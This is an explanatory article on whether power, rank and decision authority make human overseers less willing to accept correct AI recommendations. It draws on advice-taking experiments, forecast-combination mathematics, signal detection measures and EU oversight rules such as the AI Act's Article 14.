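# How Rank and Felt Power Affect Whether Human Overseers Accept Correct AI Advice

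## Advice, authority and the overseer's decision

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer checks an AI system's recommendation before it takes effect and can accept, change or override it. Governments and companies treat oversight as a safeguard against faulty systems, but it only helps if overseers let good recommendations through and stop bad ones. In research on advice from other people, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) report in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* that those who feel powerful give advice less weight. If the same holds for advice from AI, overseers with more authority may be more likely to disregard correct recommendations.

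A police case shows the kind of decision at stake. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, a force in the north-east of England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), an algorithm that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. An officer then decided whether to charge the suspect or release them onto a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint. The officer had the last word. In practice officers frequently went along with the tool, according to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). (The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, is the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.)

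Each such decision can end in one of four ways:

| | Officer accepts | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct advice used | Correct advice thrown away |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Error goes through | Error caught |

The EDPS describes Durham as a classic case of automation bias, meaning that officers deferred to the machine even though they held ultimate authority. Frequent agreement isn't enough to support that conclusion. If HART was usually right, officers who usually followed it were usually accepting correct advice, which is the top left cell. Telling deference from good judgment requires knowing how often the tool was right and what each officer would have decided without it. Police rarely learn either. A force finds out only much later whether a released suspect reoffends, and it never finds out what a suspect in custody would have done if released.

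### The advice-taking experiment

Psychologists avoid this problem in the laboratory by asking questions with known answers and recording people's own answers before they see any advice. The standard design is called the judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is the participant who makes the decision.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three typical advice-taking experiments online with 1,500 participants in total. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, saw another number as advice, and then gave a final estimate. They could keep their first estimate, adopt the advice or choose any other number. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" and others that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. The advice was otherwise the same, so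 any difference in how participants used it came from the label.

The usual measure of the result is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses 200 people, receives advice of 300, and settles on 230. The participant has moved 30 of the 100 people separating the first guess from the advice, so the weight is 0.3. A final answer of 200 would give a weight of 0, 250 would give 0.5, and 300 would give 1.

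Some people move away from the advice. A participant who hears 300 and drops from 200 to 180 has a weight of −0.2. Researchers usually record this as 0, which slightly raises the average weight. A bigger limitation is that the formula doesn't include the correct answer. A weight of 0.3 looks the same whether the advice was perfect or terrible, so researchers can call a low weight a mistake only if they also know how good the advice was. Bogert and colleagues dealt with this in their first two experiments by always giving the correct count as advice.

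A meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 346 results from 53 articles, with 17,296 participants in all, found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), meaning that they moved about two-fifths of the way towards it. The true figure may be lower, because the analysts found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published record. The description of the adviser mattered most. Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers described as high in quality, 0.37 to those described in neutral terms and 0.32 to those described as poor. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

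Researchers commonly take 0.5, the weight of a plain average, as the benchmark, so 0.39 is too low. They call the shortfall egocentric discounting, the general tendency to give one's own judgement more weight than its accuracy deserves. One explanation is that people can see the reasons behind their own estimate but not the adviser's. Consistent with this, they take more advice when they say they know little about the subject or when the question is hard. Another explanation is that people give more weight to the risk of being misled by a middling adviser than to the benefit of being helped by one. Confidence also makes people less receptive to advice. See and colleagues point out that confidence and accuracy are positively but often only weakly correlated, so people can feel sure of themselves and dismiss advice on the very questions they have got wrong.

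The average may not apply directly to overseers. In 111 of the 129 data sets, participants received the advice through a computer, usually from an anonymous stranger, which is closer to a recommendation on a screen than to a colleague's opinion given in person. But the analysts did not code whether participants had power or rank, and they did not examine participants' expertise. They also looked only at numerical estimates, where people can move partway towards the advice. A Durham officer had to either charge a suspect or not. When the only choices are to accept or override, weight on advice is no longer a useful measure, so researchers count right and wrong acceptances instead.

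### Felt power, rank, seniority, decision authority and skill

The word "authority" covers several things that one person often has at once, but that have quite different effects on how that person should treat advice.

- **Felt power** is a person's own sense of being able to control what happens to others, whatever their formal position.
- **Rank** is a person's formal position in a hierarchy.
- **Seniority** is length of service or breadth of responsibility. It usually comes with both rank and skill.
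- **Decision authority** is the right to make the final decision whatever the advice says.
- **Skill** is how good a person's judgement is without any advice.

See and colleagues distinguish holding a position of power from feeling powerful. Researchers have typically defined power by position, as the capacity to influence others, which comes partly from control over resources, rewards or punishments. Psychologists also study power as a state of mind that cues can trigger and that changes how people think. An experimenter can make a student feel powerful for a session without raising the student's rank or skill.

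Outside the laboratory, too, people can have skill without decision authority, or decision authority with hardly any felt power. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, and Ofqual's own external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. The EDPS also warns that operators who have the formal right to override a system may not use it, because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to question it.

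So a finding about one of these may not hold for another. See and colleagues propose that confidence links power to ignoring advice. If feeling powerful makes people surer of themselves without making them more accurate, they will discount advice they need. Skill can also make people surer, but a skilled person has better grounds for it. A specialist may be right to give a weak system's advice a weight of 0.1, while a novice led by an experiment to do the same would be making a mistake.

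Seniority is the hardest of the five to interpret. Suppose a hospital finds that its senior doctors override an AI system more often than its junior doctors do. The senior doctors have higher rank, more practice and probably more felt power, and they may also get harder cases. The hospital cannot tell from this comparison alone which of these caused the overrides, or whether the overrides were errors.

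### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, or rejecting such advice when it is right. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, describes these as rigid attitudes of blind acceptance and rejection on principle, and says either can lead to worse decisions than the system would make alone.

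The same person can easily accept wrong advice in some cases and reject correct advice in others, although the phrase "rigid attitudes" suggests two kinds of people, the credulous and the stubborn. Suppose a tool makes a yes-or-no recommendation on each of 100 suspects and is right about 80 of them. One officer accepts the 80 right recommendations, overrides the 20 wrong ones, and makes no mistakes. A colleague accepts 60 of the right recommendations, overrides the other 20, and accepts all 20 of the wrong ones. The colleague makes 40 mistakes, twice as many as the tool would have made unchecked. Both officers accepted 80 recommendations, so a supervisor who tracked only the override rate could not tell them apart.

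It is easy to see how someone might end up like the second officer. The EDPS notes that operators tend to defer to a system when it works on complex or specialised data. Aversion is particularly likely after people have seen an algorithm make a mistake. An officer could accept a score built from records too complicated to check, then reject a sound score the next day because they remember a recent error by the tool.

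Researchers separate the two errors by recording the overseer's own answer before the advice appears, as in the crowd-counting experiment. The hit rate is how often an overseer whose own answer is wrong adopts correct AI advice. The false alarm rate is how often an overseer whose own answer is right adopts incorrect AI advice. Someone who adopts the advice 90% of the time in both situations is merely compliant, and someone who adopts it 10% of the time in both is merely resistant. An overseer with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% shows discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. If power made people reject more advice of every kind, both rates would fall, and whether decisions got worse overall would depend on how often the system was right.

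The third experiment by Bogert and colleagues gives some idea of how well ordinary people tell good advice from bad. Half of the advice was the true count and half was double the true count. Participants gave the doubled counts less weight than the true ones, by about 0.11 when the advice supposedly came from a crowd of people and by a little over 0.14 when it supposedly came from an algorithm. They reacted more strongly to the algorithm's errors, but both drops are small for advice that was wrong by a factor of two.

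Algorithm aversion is also easy to confuse with egocentric discounting. A participant who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.3, and would give a person's advice the same weight, shows egocentric discounting but not algorithm aversion. Only a comparison between the two sources can reveal aversion. In the experiments by Bogert and colleagues, that comparison mostly showed algorithm appreciation, meaning that participants gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

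### What European law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets some duties for providers, who develop "high-risk" AI systems, and others for deployers, the organisations that use them.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and halt it safely. Overseers must also be able to keep in mind that they may come to trust the output too readily, which the Article calls automation bias, and to decide not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts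 on it. This two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 26 puts a matching duty on deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*) and give them the necessary support.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both in July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that Annex III of the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must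 comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The a delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026.

The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation cannot avoid this restriction by adding a human who routinely applies the machine's output. Under European guidance, the human review must be meaningful, and someone with the authority and competence to change the decision should carry it out.

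The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, applies the same idea to office practice. It lists expertise and authorisation under separate headings, which is sensible because an operator can easily have one without the other. Under the checklist, operators' task descriptions should state explicitly that they may override the system. Operators should be able to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal, their training should cover automation bias, and the institution should record and analyse every override.

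These rules guard mainly against one of the two errors, excessive trust in AI advice. Article 14 names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, and the training in the EDPS checklist aims to prevent excessive trust. All of the rules also call for overseers to have authority, which may lead people to pay less attention to advice. Overseers need some authority because they are no safeguard if they cannot change anything, as the Ofqual advisory group found. But the authority in these rules is the right to make decisions, while the claim about power and advice is at least partly about how powerful people feel. A junior clerk can have the right to override the AI without feeling powerful. The rules would have a hidden drawback only if that right, or the rank and felt power that often come with it, made overseers worse at accepting correct advice.

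## How much weight correct advice deserves

An overseer who gives advice little weight makes a mistake only if the advice deserved more. How much weight it deserved depends on how accurate the overseer and the AI system each are. There is an exact answer for numerical estimates and a simple model for accept-or-override decisions.

### The best weight on a numerical estimate

Suppose an overseer and an AI both estimate the number of people in a photograph. Assume that neither of them tends to guess too high or too low (their errors are unbiased) and that the size of one's error gives no clue to the other's (their errors are independent). Write σ_H for the standard deviation of the overseer's errors, which is roughly their typical size, and σ_AI for the AI's. If the overseer gives the advice a weight of w, the final error is (1 − w) times the overseer's own error plus w times the AI's error.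 The mean squared error is then

MSE(w) = (1 − w)² σ_H² + w² σ_AI²

This is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when (1 − w) σ_H² = w σ_AI². Solving for w gives

best weight on advice = σ_H² / (σ_H² + σ_AI²)

The best weight on the advice is the overseer's own error variance (the squared standard deviation) divided by the sum of the overseer's and adviser's error variances. The method comes from forecasting, where Bates and Granger worked out the best combination of two forecasts in 1969, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Forecast combinations*. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) apply it to advice in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. They point out that the best weight is never exactly 0 or 1 if both people make some errors. Even a poor adviser's independent estimate contains some information.

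Suppose the overseer's errors have a standard deviation of 20 people and the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the AI's advice is 400/500, or 0.8.

| Weight on advice | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (advice ignored) | 400 | 20.0 |
| 0.19 | 266 | 16.3 |
| 0.28 | 215 | 14.7 |
| 0.5 (plain average) | 125 | 11.2 |
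| 0.8 (best) | 80 | 8.9 |
| 1 (advice adopted) | 100 | 10.0 |

The weights of 0.28 and 0.19 are realistic, since researchers have measured both in experiments on power and advice between people. At either weight, this overseer does much better than by ignoring the AI and much worse than by copying it. The overseer is more accurate than the AI alone only at weights between 0.6 and 1.

The added error grows with the square of the distance from the best weight. An overseer who gives the advice a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.8 adds only 5 to the mean squared error, while one who uses 0.28 adds 135. A further drop from 0.28 to 0.19 adds another 51. If power caused that further drop, it would increase the error substantially, but ordinary egocentric discounting would still account for most of the added error.

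Bednarik and Schultze also model people who overrate themselves, by assuming that a judge misjudges the ratio of the two variances by some factor. In this example, an overseer who overrates their own relative accuracy threefold gives the AI a weight of 0.57, and the mean squared error rises only from 80 to 106. A tenfold misjudgement lowers the weight to 0.28, and the overseer then behaves as if the AI's typical error were 1.6 times their own, when it is really half. A weight of 0.19 requires a seventeenfold misjudgement.

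Average weights can also overstate how well people use advice, because many people don't adjust partway. Bednarik and Schultze cite four experiments by Soll and Larrick in which participants chose one of the two estimates outright in nearly half of cases, averaged them in about a fifth, and used some other weight in the rest. Suppose an overseer adopts the AI's figure in 28% of cases and ignores it in the other 72%, without being able to tell when it is the better estimate. The average weight is still 0.28, but the mean squared error is 316, compared with 215 for an overseer who gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.28 every time.

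Picking one estimate outright is also riskier for an overconfident person than adjusting partway toward the AI's estimate. With a threefold misjudgement, the overseer still thinks the AI is slightly more accurate and adopts its figure, which gives a mean squared error of 100. With a fivefold misjudgement, the overseer keeps their own figure and the error is 400. Adjusting partway with the same fivefold misjudgement would give an error of 143.

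### Shared errors and plain averaging

Overseers and AI systems often work from the same file, and a blurry photograph can mislead both, so their errors are often correlated. If ρ is the correlation, the best weight becomes

best weight on advice = (σ_H² − ρ σ_H σ_AI) / (σ_H² + σ_AI² − 2ρ σ_H σ_AI)

The derivation is the same as before, with an extra term for the shared error. *Combination of Forecasts*, a set of university teaching notes, gives it step by step. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 raises the best weight on the advice from 0.8 to 0.89. At 0.5 the best weight is 1, so the overseer's own estimate no longer adds anything.

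At higher correlations the best weight is above 1. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the best weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1 once the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 10/20. With a correlation of 0.6, an overseer who guessed 200 and received advice of 300 should answer about 308. If the two tend to err in the same direction and the overseer errs further, the truth probably lies on the far side of the AI's estimate. Hardly anyone could apply such a weight reliably.

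Shared errors strengthen the case for following whoever is more accurate, so they are a reason to discount the AI only if the AI is the less accurate of the two. If the overseer's errors had a standard deviation of 10 and the AI's had a standard deviation of 20, the best weight on the AI would be 0.2 with independent errors and 0 with a correlation of 0.5.

If a person and their adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5, however correlated their errors are. That is why researchers use a plain average as the benchmark when they don't know who is more skilled. See and colleagues note that in typical advice-taking tasks, people find it very hard to tell how their accuracy compares with their adviser's. Averaging is also fairly safe. If the errors are independent, it improves on the person's own estimate as long as the adviser's error variance is less than three times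 the person's.

Forecasters have found that simple averages are surprisingly hard to beat, even with data on past accuracy. Wang and colleagues report that they often do better than more sophisticated weights that should in theory win. In the M4 forecasting competition, a simple equal-weight combination came third for yearly data. Claeskens and colleagues explain that forecasters have to estimate the best weights, and those estimates contain errors. Suppose the overseer in the example aims for 0.8 but lands above or below it at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. This variation adds 45 to the mean squared error of 80, giving 125, which is the same error the overseer would get by always splitting the difference.

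But overseers sometimes know how their skill compares with the AI's. A developer may have tested the AI on thousands of cases with known answers, and an organisation may have records of how its staff performed before it adopted the AI. The 0.5 standard is lenient when the AI is clearly more accurate than its overseer and too demanding when the AI is clearly less accurate.

Systematic errors also reduce the weight that advice deserves. If the AI in the example always counted 20 people too many on top of its random errors, its best weight would fall from 0.8 to 0.44. An overseer who had learned about this fault from experience with the system could subtract 20 and go back to 0.8.

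### When the overseer can only accept or override

An officer who must either charge a suspect or not can't move 80% of the way towards the AI's recommendation. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, model this kind of decision. They assume that an overseer who already agrees with the AI sticks with the shared answer, so the advice matters only when the two disagree. Write p_H for the overseer's accuracy without advice, p_AI for the AI's accuracy, HR for the hit rate and FAR for the false alarm rate. If the overseer's errors and the AI's are independent,

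final accuracy = p_H p_AI + p_H (1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) p_AI HR

The terms cover the three ways an overseer can end up right: the overseer and the AI were both right from the start, the overseer was right and rejected wrong advice, or the overseer was wrong and adopted correct advice.

Suppose an overseer is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, we would expect both to be right in 595, only the AI in 255, only the overseer in 105, and neither in 45.

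| Overseer's behaviour | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Accepts little | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Accepts more | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Always sides with whoever is right | 1 | 0 | 0.955 |

The overseer with a hit rate of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.2 has some ability to tell right advice from wrong and catches 84 of the AI's 105 correctable errors, but also rejects half of the 255 recommendations that would have fixed a mistake. The organisation would make fewer errors if this overseer approved everything without looking. To do better than blanket approval while still catching 84 errors, the overseer would need a hit rate above about 0.67.

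Overseers should not necessarily approve everything. The model counts all errors equally, but some are much worse than others, so an overseer who seems stubborn may be acting sensibly. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, an overseer who cannot tell the two apart should override the AI whenever they disagree with it, even though the AI is right in 71% of those disagreements.

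Overseers also have less reason to override an AI when they share its errors. If the AI went wrong only on cases that the overseer also got wrong, the overseer would have no AI errors to catch, and every override would be a mistake. Overseers similarly have less reason to override an AI that is far more accurate than they are. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much more accurate than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from considering their opinions.

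### A shift towards rejection or a loss of discrimination

Authority could lower the accuracy of accept-or-override decisions in two ways. It could make overseers more reluctant to accept advice of any kind, or it could make them worse at telling right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues separate these with two quantities from signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise:

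d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −0.84. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means a general tendency to reject advice, while people who tend to accept it have a negative c. The overseer with rates of 0.5 and 0.2 has a d′ of 0.84 and a c of 0.42, and the overseer with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 has a d′ of 0.76 and a c of 0.90. So the two are about equally good at judging the advice and differ mainly in how willing they are to take it.

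The table shows the effect of promotion if it changes only one of these quantities. It starts from an overseer with rates of 0.5 and 0.2, then either raises c to 0.90 or reduces d′ to zero.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy if overseer 0.70, AI 0.85 | Accuracy if overseer 0.85, AI 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before promotion | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Shift towards rejection | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
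| Discrimination lost | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The false alarm rate, or how often overseers accept wrong advice, falls when they become more reluctant to accept advice and rises when they become worse at telling correct advice from wrong. The hit rate, or how often they accept correct advice, drops to about a third in both cases, so it hardly helps to distinguish them. An experiment that gives participants only correct advice can therefore show that powerful people accept less of it, but the experimenter has to include some wrong advice to find out why.

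The cause matters because a shift towards rejection lowers accuracy when the AI is better than the overseer, but can raise it slightly when the overseer is better, as the last column shows. A loss of discrimination lowers accuracy in both cases. In the last column, it leaves a good overseer with an accuracy of 0.80, below the 0.85 they would have reached without the AI.

Guo and colleagues measure the two kinds of loss without assuming normal distributions. They record how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree, then calculate the best score anyone could get by siding with it that often. The gap between that score and the best possible score overall is the loss from accepting the AI's advice too often or too rarely. Any further shortfall in the person's actual score is the loss from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

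They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants sided with the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from siding with it on the wrong questions. The main calculation probably exaggerates that loss, because it compares participants with an ideal decision-maker fitted to the same answers that the calculation scores, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

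Other researchers have also found that people are poor at judging when to rely on an algorithm. According to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advisers who work with an algorithm, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people relied too much on algorithms when their own insight was worth more, and too little when it was worth less.

Theories about power make conflicting predictions. If power inflates confidence across the board, overseers should become more reluctant to accept both correct and incorrect advice. But See and colleagues also cite evidence that powerful people are less affected by cues around them. In one study, participants led to feel powerful drew pictures that were less influenced by the examples they had seen. An overseer who paid less attention to the details of a recommendation would probably be worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. However,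 See and colleagues acknowledge research in which powerful people focused better on information relevant to their goals, which could make overseers better at it. Only data on acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect advice can show which effect dominates.

### Why a low weight proves nothing by itself

Suppose a senior radiologist and a trainee measure tumours with help from the same AI. The standard deviation of the errors is 1 mm for the senior, 4 mm for the trainee and 2 mm for the AI. If all the errors are independent, the best weight on the AI is 0.2 for the senior and 0.8 for the trainee. With these weights, both doctors would be making the best use of the AI, though a hospital manager might mistake the senior's low weight for arrogance. If the senior's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, the senior would be right to ignore the AI.

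See and colleagues accept that people who are substantially more accurate than others should rely more on their own judgement.

So researchers need to know how accurate the person and the AI each are, and how much their errors overlap, before they can call a low weight on the AI's advice a mistake.

Experiments can partly avoid this problem by randomly assigning who feels powerful. The two groups then have the same skill on average, so the same weight on advice is best for both, and skill can't explain a difference between them. Whether the difference is harmful still depends on how much weight people gave the advice to begin with. People usually give too little weight to an adviser as good as themselves, so a further drop makes them less accurate. The same drop would help people who trusted a poor AI too much.

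### The value of having the last word

People may also override advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to measure whether people value the right to decide for its own sake, and found that a large majority of their participants did. Someone with this preference will accept a somewhat worse expected result to keep control.

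*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested why people in France and Japan value control over decisions, separating the desire for power from the desires for independence from others and for self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. If that holds for overseers, a junior clerk may be as reluctant as a director to let a machine decide, and promotion needn't increase that reluctance.

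These findings are about a preference for holding the right to decide, which an overseer still holds after accepting a recommendation. The preference would lead to overrides only if accepting felt like handing the decision over. That seems plausible for someone who approves an AI's recommendations all day, but it is a further assumption.

If accepting does feel that way, overseers should shift towards rejecting advice, and the size of the shift should depend on the stakes. In the earlier example, the overseer has an accuracy of 0.70 and the AI has 0.85. If a right answer is worth €100 to the overseer, and the two disagree and the overseer has no other information, following the AI is worth about €42 more on average than overriding it. An overseer who would pay €50 to have their own way will override. If a right answer is worth €1,000, following the AI is worth about €417 more, and the same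 overseer will accept. An overseer who overrides out of overconfidence has no such reason to switch when the stakes rise, because they expect their own answer to be right.

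## Experiments on power and advice between people

People who feel powerful seem to give advice less weight, though the effect is probably much smaller than some experiments suggest. The evidence comes mainly from two papers. See and colleagues ran four studies with 651 participants in total. In two, they made some people feel powerful by having them write about a time when they had power, and in the other two they asked people how powerful they already felt. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, used a similar writing task and reported effects several times as large. In all these studies the advice came, or appeared to come, from other people.

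### Writing about having or lacking power

See and colleagues recruited 254 adults online, showed them photographs of three jars of coins and asked them to estimate how much money was in each. About a third of the participants then spent about two minutes writing about an experience in which they had power, such as being in a position to evaluate other people. Another third wrote about an experience in which they lacked power, and the rest described the meals they had eaten in the past 72 hours. Everyone then rated their confidence in their first estimates, saw another person's estimates and gave final answers. Participants didn't know that the other person's estimates were actually the correct amounts, rounded to the nearest dollar.

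| What participants wrote about | Weight on advice | Confidence in first estimates (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Having power | 0.19 | 4.32 |
| Recent meals | 0.26 | 3.96 |
| Lacking power | 0.28 | 3.90 |

The group that wrote about having power gave the advice significantly less weight than either of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. So the effect seems to come from feeling powerful, not from feeling powerless. The powerful group had no better reason to trust themselves, since everyone made their first estimates before the writing task and the groups were about equally accurate.

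Because the advice was correct, someone who moves 28% of the way toward it keeps roughly 72% of their original error, and someone who moves 19% of the way keeps roughly 81%. The powerful group ignored more of the correct advice than the others did, though every group ignored most of it.

See and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out whether power harms accuracy when some advice is bad, because anyone who takes less advice that is always right will end up less accurate. They asked 126 undergraduates to estimate tuition fees at seven American universities. This time the advice was real answers from earlier students, picked at random. Participants wrote by hand for five minutes about having or lacking power, and there was no neutral group. Those who wrote about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who wrote about lacking it (p = .037, so a difference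 at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if power had no effect).

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The powerful group's final answers were off by $10,015 on average and the other group's by $8,748, but this difference was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .086). In their general discussion, See and colleagues call the powerful group's final judgements "significantly less accurate", which is too strong for that comparison.

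The researchers also compared each participant's final error with the error that participant would have made by always averaging their own estimate with the adviser's. The groups differed more clearly on this measure. The low-power group's error was $498 larger than averaging would have produced, and the high-power group's was $1,542 larger (p = .013). The paper reports an effect size of 0.45, which would be very large, but the accompanying test statistic implies about 0.05.

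Even so, the $1,044 gap between the two groups' shortfalls is surprisingly large. A difference of 0.06 in the weight given to advice moves an estimate by only $600 for every $10,000 between the person's first answer and the advice. The powerful group may have ignored advice mainly on the universities where it would have helped most. They may also have started slightly further from the truth by chance, so that the same low weight led to larger errors. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that feeling powerful makes people use advice of mixed quality less, and more tentative evidence that it makes them less accurate.

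Sixty-six of the 126 students, chosen at random, could also win a $50 gift card if they were among the ten most accurate. The prize made no significant difference to how much advice students took or to the effect of power. This fits overconfidence better than a desire for control as an explanation, because a desire for control should matter less when accuracy is rewarded. But a small chance at $50 is a weak incentive and may not have affected anyone's behavior.

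### How much of the effect is confidence?

See and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence. They suggest that people learn to associate power with confidence because the powerful people they meet tend to act confidently, so a reminder of power also brings confidence to mind.

In both experiments, the powerful group was more confident in its first estimates but not more accurate. In the tuition experiment, See and colleagues asked participants how many of the seven fees they had estimated to within $2,000. The powerful group overestimated its number of correct first answers by 2.63, and the other group by 1.80. Both groups became more confident after seeing the advice and revising their answers, even though the powerful group revised very little. See and colleagues speculate that powerful participants gained confidence from sticking with their first answers, and the others from listening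 to the advice.

The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether confidence explains power's effect on the use of advice. They first estimated how strongly power predicted weight on advice, then added confidence to the same statistical model. If power works through confidence, the coefficient for power should then shrink. In the tuition experiment, it shrank from −0.21 to −0.11 and was no longer significant. In the coin experiment, it shrank only from −0.16 to −0.14 and remained significant. Confidence therefore accounts for about half of the effect in the tuition experiment, which was the smaller of the two, but only about an eighth in the coin experiment.

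Even these shares depend on the assumption that confident people do not differ from others in other ways that affect how they use advice. They may differ, because the experimenters randomised who wrote about power but not who felt confident. A mediation analysis would then wrongly attribute some of the effect of those differences to confidence. A short questionnaire also measures confidence imperfectly, which would make its role look smaller than it is.

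See and colleagues tested two other explanations. In the coin experiment, they measured perspective taking, the habit of considering other people's points of view, and found no significant link between it and the use of advice. In a separate study, where they measured power instead of inducing it, mood did not explain the results. They also mention that people in powerful roles may think they are supposed to appear confident and that taking advice is a sign of weakness. That could matter a lot in an office, but it seems less likely to explain what participants did on a computer with no colleagues watching.

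### Expert advisers and competitiveness

A sensible decision-maker should at least listen more to experts than to novices. Tost and colleagues report that people who feel powerful don't.

In the first experiment, 107 students estimated the weights of three people from photographs and earned $1 for each estimate within 10 pounds of the truth. They then wrote four or five sentences about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or their last trip to the supermarket. The experimenters presented this as an unrelated study of vivid writing. Finally, the students estimated the same three weights again, this time with advice that was always within 5% of the true weight. Students who had written about having power (the high-power group) ignored the advice completely in 65.6% of their judgements, compared with 34.2% for the supermarket group and 25.7% for those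 who had written about someone having power over them (the low-power group). The low-power group adopted the advice outright in 37.8% of judgements, compared with 3.0% for the high-power group.

In the second experiment, a different group of 132 students estimated the money in jars of coins, with advice from someone described either as experienced (ten practice rounds with feedback) or as having had no such practice. High-power participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.14, and low-power participants gave it 0.63. The third experiment used the weight-guessing task again, with 199 students, and the experimenters described the adviser either as among the top 5% of earlier performers or as average.

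| Experiment and adviser | Advice ignored, high power | Advice ignored, low power |
|---|---|---|
| 1: ability not stated | 65.6% | 25.7% |
| 2: inexperienced | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| 2: experienced | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| 3: average performer | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| 3: top 5% | 56.0% | 6.7% |

Low-power participants ignored better advisers much less often than weaker ones. High-power participants ignored both at about the same rate.

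The result for expert advisers is less secure than it looks in the table. In the second experiment, the test of whether power changed people's response to the adviser's experience gave p = .056, just above the usual .05 threshold, although Tost and colleagues call it significant. The third experiment gave a clearer result (p < .01). The comparisons of how often people ignored advice also seem to treat each participant's three judgements as independent. This exaggerates the certainty, because someone who ignores advice on one photograph will probably ignore it on the next. The main analyses, which use average weights, avoid this mistake.

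Participants could tell the advisers apart only by their descriptions. In the second experiment, everyone received the same figures, the average guesses from a pilot study, so the "experienced" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The experiments therefore test whether people respond to an adviser's credentials, not whether they can spot a wrong recommendation. The equal treatment of experts and novices could mean that feeling powerful makes people worse at distinguishing between advisers. It could also mean that power made people reject nearly all advice, which would leave little room for a difference to appear, and experiments of this size could easily miss a small one.

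Tost and colleagues explain the result with a theory about status. One person's power over another depends on how much the other needs them. An expert has knowledge that the decision-maker needs, so accepting the expert's advice means admitting some dependence. In their theory, powerful people respond by competing with the expert over who is right. Competing makes them more confident, which leads them to dismiss the advice. Novices pose no such threat, and powerful people ignore them only because they expect poor advice.

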